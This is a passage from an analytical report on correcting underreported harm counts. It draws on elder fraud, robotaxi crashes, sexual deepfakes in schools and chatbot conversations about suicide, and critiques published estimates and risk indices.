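Users can also donate their own data. WildChat, a public collection of about a million chatbot conversations, came from people who got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for letting researchers record what they wrote. Donations give researchers the real text, which neither a company's summary nor a test account can provide, but the people with the most to hide are the least likely to volunteer. Donations are also better for studying common behaviour than rare crises. If 0.15% of users have a conversation about suicidal plans in a given week, a week's chats from 1,000 donors would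 include one or two such users, and researchers would need 100,000 donors to find about 150.

Families can sometimes donate the conversations of a user who has died. Laura Reiley, Rottenberg's mother, found her daughter's conversations after her daughter's death and has urged OpenAI to give researchers access to those of other users who have died, according to Giacomazzo's *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role*. Such a collection could show how the chatbot behaved in the worst cases, but not how common those cases are or how many people it steered towards help.

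A company can instead analyze its own data to answer outsiders' questions. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic let outside partners, including the evaluation group METR, commission analyses of Claude conversations from April and May. The partners received summaries of groups of similar conversations. Anthropic paid for the analyses and reviewed every summary before releasing it, partly to protect users' privacy. Partners could not check results against the conversations themselves. The pilot also left out business customers, so it couldn't cover chatbots that employers deploy. Still, a similar arrangement could settle some of the questions about OpenAI's 0.15%, since outsiders could request the same estimate under several definitions and see how much it changed.

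The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to give qualified researchers access to public data, such as posts and view counts. Since 29 October 2025, researchers vetted by a national regulator can also request internal data if they need it to study serious risks to the public, such as harm to minors. The platform may ask the regulator to narrow a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken its security.

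So far the law has mostly led to disputes over access. In October 2025 the European Commission accused Meta and TikTok of breaching the rules by failing to give researchers adequate access to public data. That December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to such data. Neither case produced an estimate of how often people were harmed. The rules also don't cover chatbots that aren't part of a very large platform or search engine.

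For the harms in this report, the right to internal data matters more than the right to public data, because most sexual deepfakes of students and most conversations about suicide are private. Grok's public posts were an exception. A vetted researcher could ask Instagram for users' answers to its survey of bad experiences, broken down by age, or for a random sample of complaints about fake nude images with the outcome of each. With the complaints and a survey of the same users, she could work out what share of victims had complained to the platform. This would give a reporting rate for one platform without a whistleblower or a lawsuit.

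## How should corrected figures be used in risk assessment?

A risk assessment usually multiplies how often a harm happens by how bad it is, so any error in the frequency carries through to the result. When the frequency is a count of reports scaled up by a multiplier, the multiplier is often the least reliable number in the calculation. In two American precedents, correcting for unreported fraud produces a ninefold range, while correcting for unreported car crashes barely changes the conclusion.

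### Fraud that older Americans don't report

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, reports to Congress each year on fraud against people aged 60 and over. People in this age group reported losing about $3 billion in 2025, but the FTC estimates that they actually lost between $13.3 billion and $119.5 billion, according to *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress* (Rijo, 2026). The estimate for 2024 was $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion, and *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (FTC, 2025) explains how the agency calculated it.

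The best-known complaint rate for fraud is 4.8%, which implies a multiplier of about 21. *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Anderson, 2021) calculates this rate from FTC surveys in 2005, 2011 and 2017. Victims complained to someone other than family and friends in about 45% of cases, but they complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau (a private group that handles consumer complaints) in only 4.8%. Most of these frauds were small, with a median loss of $100 in the 2017 survey.

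The FTC cites the 4.8% as background but builds its range on a different study. Raval (2020), in *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?*, took nine fraud cases in which the FTC had the victims' names and searched the agency's complaint database for them. In cases with an average loss under $1,000, only 2.0% of victims had complained, compared with 6.7% in cases with a higher average loss. These rates imply multipliers of 50 and about 15, which give the following totals when applied to losses reported by people of all ages in 2024.

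| Size of loss | Reported | High estimate | Low estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | $0.15 billion | × 50 = $7.7 billion | × 50 = $7.7 billion |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | $0.79 billion | × 15 = $11.8 billion | × 15 = $11.8 billion |
| $10,000 or more | $11.8 billion | × 15 = $176 billion | × 1 = $11.8 billion |
| Total | $12.7 billion | $196 billion | $31 billion |

The two estimates differ only in the multiplier for large losses, which make up 93% of the reported money. None of Raval's nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more, so nobody knows what that multiplier should be. The high estimate assumes that someone who lost $200,000 is as unlikely to complain as someone who lost $2,000, while the low estimate assumes that everyone who lost $10,000 or more complained. In the 2025 figures, the 6% of older victims who lost at least $100,000 account for 70% of the age group's reported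 losses (Inland News Today, *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025*, 2026). The FTC acknowledges that underreporting of high losses "is not well understood" (quoted in Novak, *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting*, 2026). Another survey of ordinary consumers would do little to narrow the range because it would find so few people who had lost that much.

The uncertainty also affects how to divide an enforcement budget, because scams that cost people less than $1,000 make up 25% of all losses in the low estimate and 4% in the high one.

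Another problem is that only about 46% of fraud reports in 2025 included the person's age. The FTC assumes that people who leave out their age are as likely to be over 60 as people who give it, and that the two groups lost similar amounts. This is partly why the high estimate is 40 times the reported $3 billion, even though the method multiplies large losses by only 15.

Novak notes that the FTC's report has no data on scams that use AI. Mengesha and colleagues tried to fill the gap using complaints to the FBI about a type of cryptocurrency investment fraud that the FBI associates with AI-generated media. There were about 62,000 such complaints in 2025, and multiplying by 20, based on Anderson's 4.8%, gives 1.24 million victims. That multiplier fits poorly because it describes people who typically lost $100, while the average loss in the 2024 complaints was about $138,000. Multiplying the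 $5.8 billion in reported 2024 losses to this type of fraud by 20 gives $116 billion, almost four times the FTC's low estimate for all fraud that year. Only about 4,400 investment fraud complaints in 2025 mentioned AI, so the starting count could also be about 14 times too high.

### Crashes that police never record

Robotaxi companies have to report even minor crashes, but human drivers often don't call the police. Comparing the raw figures therefore makes human drivers look safer than they are. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, estimates that police records miss about 32% of injury crashes and 60% of crashes that only damage property, so correcting the police counts means multiplying them by about 1.5 and 2.5 respectively.

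In 2023 a team led by Kristofer Kusano at the robotaxi company Waymo compared 7.1 million driverless miles with human driving in the same areas, using the injury multiplier to correct the human crash rate. Waymo's cars had 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, 85% fewer than the 2.78 for human drivers. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 1.9 and the reduction 78%. Waymo's rate is based on only three crashes, so the true rate could be as high as about 1.2, but that is still below the uncorrected human rate.

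The correction matters more for crashes of any severity, because police miss so many minor ones. Waymo's cars did significantly better than three human benchmarks on that measure and did not differ significantly from three others.

The 32% is a national average, and police practice varies between cities. But even where police recorded every injury crash, the multiplier would be 1 and the reduction would still be 78%. A more serious problem is that "injury" may mean different things in Waymo's data and the benchmark data. Waymo has to report a passenger who complains of a sore neck, while many people in ordinary crashes would never mention one. This probably makes Waymo look worse than it is. Robotaxis may also drive on different streets and at different hours from the average car, and Waymo's own staff chose the benchmarks.

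Researchers can avoid much of the underreporting problem by counting outcomes that police rarely miss, such as serious injuries, or by using other records. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with those for human-driven cars, and found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. People don't file a claim after every crash either, but their reasons for not claiming differ from their reasons for not calling the police, so the agreement between the two comparisons is reassuring.

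### Three ways to carry the uncertainty

Suppose a state has 100,000 high school students, and its schools record 200 of them as targets of a sexual deepfake in one year. Researchers invite 20,000 randomly chosen students to take a survey. Of these, 12,000 answer, and 360 of them (3%) say they were targets. The state is considering a counselling service that would be worth its cost if there were at least 1,500 victims a year.

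The simplest approach is to multiply the number of reported victims by a low and a high multiplier. Nobody has measured a reporting rate for schools, so an analyst borrows a range from elsewhere, say 5% to 20%. The range roughly matches two measured rates: 7% of female victims of violence in 24 countries told a formal source, and 22% of violent crimes against American teenagers reach the police. Rates of 5% and 20% give multipliers of 20 and 5, so 200 reported victims become an estimate of 1,000 to 4,000. The break-even point of 1,500 falls inside that range, so the state can't tell whether the service is worthwhile.

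The economist Charles Manski developed a stricter approach, which calculates what the data imply if one assumes nothing about the missing people. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, list his bounds among the methods that could apply to incident databases. The school records alone show only that there are between 200 and 100,000 victims. The survey does better. Its 8,000 non-respondents might include no victims, or every one of them might be a victim:

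> lowest share = 360 ÷ 20,000 = 1.8%

> highest share = (360 + 8,000) ÷ 20,000 = 41.8%

The state therefore has between 1,800 and 41,800 victims. The upper bound is useless, but the lower bound stays above 1,500 even after sampling error reduces it to about 1,600. So the widest of the three ranges answers the question that the multipliers left open, but only if the students who said yes were right. If 1% of the respondents who were not victims said yes by mistake, the lower bound would fall to about 1,200.

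An analyst can narrow the bounds by adding one assumption at a time. If non-respondents are at most three times as likely to be victims as respondents, the upper bound falls from 41,800 to 5,400. But stronger assumptions make the result less credible, which Manski calls the "law of decreasing credibility".

The remaining option is a probability distribution, and Mengesha and colleagues use a log-normal one. It suits quantities that can't be negative and whose estimates may be wrong by a factor rather than by a fixed amount. The analyst chooses a central estimate and an uncertainty factor *u*, and the distribution puts 95% of the probability between the estimate divided by *u* and the estimate multiplied by *u*. With an estimate of 2,000 victims and a factor of 2, that range is again 1,000 to 4,000, and the chance of at least 1,500 victims is about 79%.

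| Method | Victims | At least 1,500? | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of multipliers | 1,000 to 4,000 | Can't tell | Reporting rates borrowed from other harms |
| Bounds | 1,800 to 41,800 | Yes | True answers in the survey |
| Distribution | 2,000, with 95% between 1,000 and 4,000 | 79% likely | Borrowed rates and the shape of the curve |

A single probability is convenient for a cost-benefit calculation, but it is only as reliable as the range used to calculate it. If the analyst is only 80% sure that the true number of victims is between 1,000 and 4,000, the chance of at least 1,500 victims falls slightly, from 79% to 70%, but the chance of more than 6,000 rises from about one in a thousand to one in fifty. Planning for the worst case relies on the part of the distribution with the least evidence behind it.

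### Is chatbot advice on self-harm getting safer?

Mengesha and colleagues use their distribution to classify trends into four categories. For any harm, they estimate whether exposure is rising and whether the harm per exposure is rising.

| | Harm per exposure falls | Harm per exposure rises |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rises | Mitigating: monitor closely | Escalating: urgent attention |
| Exposure falls | Receding: continue the strategy | Concentrating: targeted measures |

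A harm is "unclassifiable" if the data can't show the direction of either trend, as was the case for deepfake investment scams, AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms, and wrongful arrests after false facial recognition matches.

Their main example is their estimate of chatbot conversations about suicide and self-harm, in which harm grew more slowly than exposure between 2024 and 2025. With the figures in millions of conversations,

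> change in harm per conversation = (4 ÷ 2.4) ÷ (12 ÷ 4) ≈ 0.56

Harm per conversation fell to 56% of its former level. The paper inverts the division, giving it as 3/1.7 = 0.55. Three divided by 1.7 is about 1.76, which would mean each conversation had become more dangerous. The 0.55 is about right, and so is the category, "mitigating".

With an uncertainty factor of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure, the paper gives 58.6% to "mitigating", 31.6% to "unclassifiable" and 9.8% to "escalating". Under the paper's model, the probability that chatbots became safer per conversation is about 82%, not 58.6%. Roughly 14% of the simulated outcomes are "escalating", and only 4% are too close to call. The 58.6% is lower because the paper applies a penalty for doubt about direction. It subtracts the 14% from the 82%, counts only the remaining 69% or so as classified, and labels everything else "unclassifiable".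 Most of the 31.6% therefore comes from this penalty, not from missing data.

The model also treats the errors in harm and exposure as independent, although the harm estimate is exposure multiplied by the share of bad responses, so any error in exposure cancels when harm is divided by exposure. The fall to 0.56 comes entirely from OpenAI's grades for its own models, which Mengesha and colleagues read as about 60% bad responses until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. If those grades are right, harm per conversation would have fallen by the same amount even if the number of conversations were wrong by a factor of ten.

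The table below shows what happens if OpenAI's figures don't apply to its rivals. It uses a ChatGPT user share of 75% for 2024 and 65% for 2025, close to the paper's estimates of ChatGPT's share of web traffic.

| Assumption about rival chatbots | Bad responses overall, 2024 | 2025 | Harmful conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as ChatGPT | 60% | 33% | 2.4 to 4.0 million |
| No improvement from 60% | 60% | 43% | 2.4 to 5.1 million |
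| No improvement, and their users have three times as many such conversations | 60% | 50% | 3.6 to 10.2 million |
| Deterioration from 10% to 80% | 48% | 50% | 1.9 to 6.0 million |

The fall in harm per conversation is fairly robust. It disappears only in the last row, where the rivals start out far better than ChatGPT and become much worse within a year. The size of the fall and the total number of harmful conversations are not robust. In the third row, which is quite plausible for companion apps, the number of harmful conversations almost triples. Exposure is also uncertain because OpenAI published its 0.15% estimate of users at risk only once, in October 2025. The estimated tripling of exposure therefore reflects only growth in users. If people also became more willing to confide in chatbots, exposure grew faster than estimated.

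Total harm rises in every row, including those that count as "mitigating". Mengesha and colleagues warn that the category does not indicate how large a harm is and that readers also need the underlying estimates. A regulator who saw only the label could easily conclude that the problem was shrinking.

### When the reporting rate changes

The fraud estimates are weaker evidence than they seem that a stable reporting bias cancels out of a trend. The high estimate is nine times the low one, but between 2024 and 2025 the low estimate rose by 32%, the high one by 47% and reported losses by 25%. These growth rates are similar largely because all three figures start from the same complaints. If older people became more willing to complain in 2025, all three overstate the growth.

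Even a website redesign can change the reporting rate. The FTC cites two economists' study of a redesign that made its complaint site easier to use. Consumer reports increased substantially, and the share of older adults who filed one increased more than in any other age group. A chart covering the periods before and after the redesign would show a rise in fraud against older people that was partly due to the easier site.

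These invented examples show how far reports and real cases can diverge.

| What happens | Real cases | Reporting rate | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scandal encourages victims to come forward | 1,000 to 800 | 5% to 15% | 50 to 120 |
| A lawsuit makes institutions wary of written records | 1,000 to 1,500 | 10% to 4% | 100 to 60 |
| A new law requires companies to report | 1,000 to 1,000 | 10% to 40% | 100 to 400 |

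In the first two rows, reports and harm move in opposite directions. Real reports have risen by even more, at Penn State after the Sandusky scandal and at the CyberTipline after companies had to report child sex trafficking.

When the number of reports changes, analysts can work out how much the reporting rate would have to change to explain it, and then judge whether that is plausible. For example, Mengesha and colleagues found that reports to NHTSA of automated vehicle crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, while miles driven rose from about 57 million to 187 million. The rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles, and the paper's model gives 91% to "mitigating". But in June 2025 NHTSA stopped requiring reports of crashes with less than $1,000 of property damage, unless something else about the crash made it reportable. If the true rate had stayed at 9.4, there would have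 been about 740 more crashes in 2025 than were reported. If half of the year's reports came after the change, the new threshold would have had to exclude about three-fifths of the crashes after that date to explain the whole fall. That seems unlikely, since even a dented bumper can cost $1,000 to repair, although the threshold probably accounts for some of the fall.

The mileage needs the same check. Mengesha and colleagues estimated the industry's mileage by scaling up Waymo's miles, using two estimates of Waymo's share, 49% of the miles and 68% of the crash reports. A company's share of crashes equals its share of miles only if every company crashes equally often per mile, which an analyst would want to find out. With 49% alone, the 2025 rate is about 4.4 crashes per million miles, and with 68% alone it is about 7.5. Both are below 9.4, so the direction of the result doesn't change.

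### An incident index for insurers

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* tries to measure AI incidents relative to use, as road safety measures deaths per mile driven. Its incident index averages four series: incidents in the AI Incident Database that involve generative or other frontier AI, moderation figures from OpenAI, similar figures from Anthropic, and lawsuits. Its usage index averages the number of people who use ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, the messages they send, the volume of text and other data that models process, and business spending on model access, which counts double. Between 2023 and 2025 the incident index rose 3.8-fold and the usage index 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%.

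The paper describes biases in each series. Press coverage can raise or lower the database's count. OpenAI and Anthropic find more violations when they look harder for them, and their figures include banned accounts and removed content, which mixes harms that happened with harms the companies prevented. The number of lawsuits depends on whether lawyers have found a workable legal theory. The paper argues that some of these biases inflate the incident index, in which case the real fall was larger than 80%.

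The paper checked the result by recalculating the ratio with each series, and each pair of series, left out. The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 versions. The exception left only the companies' own figures in the incident index, and these have almost no data for 2023. No single source drives the result, but this test can't detect a bias that all the sources share. If the share of incidents that become public had fallen to a fifth of its 2023 level, incidents per unit of use would not have fallen at all. That would be a large drop, but businesses have little reason to publicise their AI failures, and their use of AI grew fastest.

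The size of the fall also depends on what the incidents are divided by. Incidents in the AI Incident Database fell by 91% relative to business spending. In the only comparison where both figures come from the same company, OpenAI's moderation actions grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025 while messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so actions per message fell by only about 12%. Much or all of that fall could come from changes in how hard OpenAI looked for violations.

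The paper concludes only that usage is rising faster than incidents. It has just three annual data points, and the index doesn't measure the absolute level of risk or the size of losses, both of which an insurer would need to set a premium. If incidents per use fell by 80% while the average loss rose fivefold, the expected cost of claims per use would be unchanged. The paper suggests that the worst incidents may be becoming more serious, from an invented refund policy in 2022 to wrongful death lawsuits in 2025. It therefore recommends that insurers price policies partly on tests of how well a system performs, which don't depend on anyone reporting a failure.

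### Decisions that survive a tenfold error

If an estimate is more than ten times the break-even point, the decision it supports would still be right if the estimate were ten times too high. Suppose a school district would spend $200,000 a year on staff training that prevents a tenth of sexual deepfake cases, and it values each prevented case at $20,000. The training is worth the money if there would otherwise be at least 100 cases a year. If the district estimates 2,000 cases, a tenfold overestimate would mean the true number is 200, which still justifies the training. If it estimates 500, the same error would mean the true number is 50, which is too few.

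| Decision | Survives a tenfold error? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Repair a failure that testers can reproduce, such as crisis alerts that don't reach parents | Yes | The failure exists however many people it has affected |
| Tell students whom to contact about a fake nude image | Yes | It costs so little that a few cases justify it |
| Require companies to publish exposure figures | Yes | The less anyone knows, the more the figures are worth |
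| Conclude that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do | No | The gap is about fivefold before any correction, though nobody suggests that the human figures are ten times too high |
| Rank two harms whose estimates differ threefold | No | The order could easily be the reverse |
| Set an insurance premium | No | The premium rises and falls in proportion to the estimate |
| Decide how many counsellors to hire | No | The state would have ten times too many or too few |

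To judge whether a policy worked, an evaluator needs evidence that the reporting rate stayed the same, which a better estimate of the total wouldn't provide. A count that is ten times too low both before and after the policy still gives the right trend, but a modest change in the reporting rate can reverse it. If a new rule cuts real cases by 20% and makes victims 30% more likely to report, reports rise by 4% and the rule looks like a failure.

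Decisions about staff and money depend on the total number of victims, but a government can make some of them in stages. The state in the survey example could start with enough counsellors for 1,800 victims, the lowest number consistent with the survey if its answers are accurate, and hire more if the waiting list grows. It couldn't commit to a building or a ten-year contract in stages, so those should wait for a better estimate.
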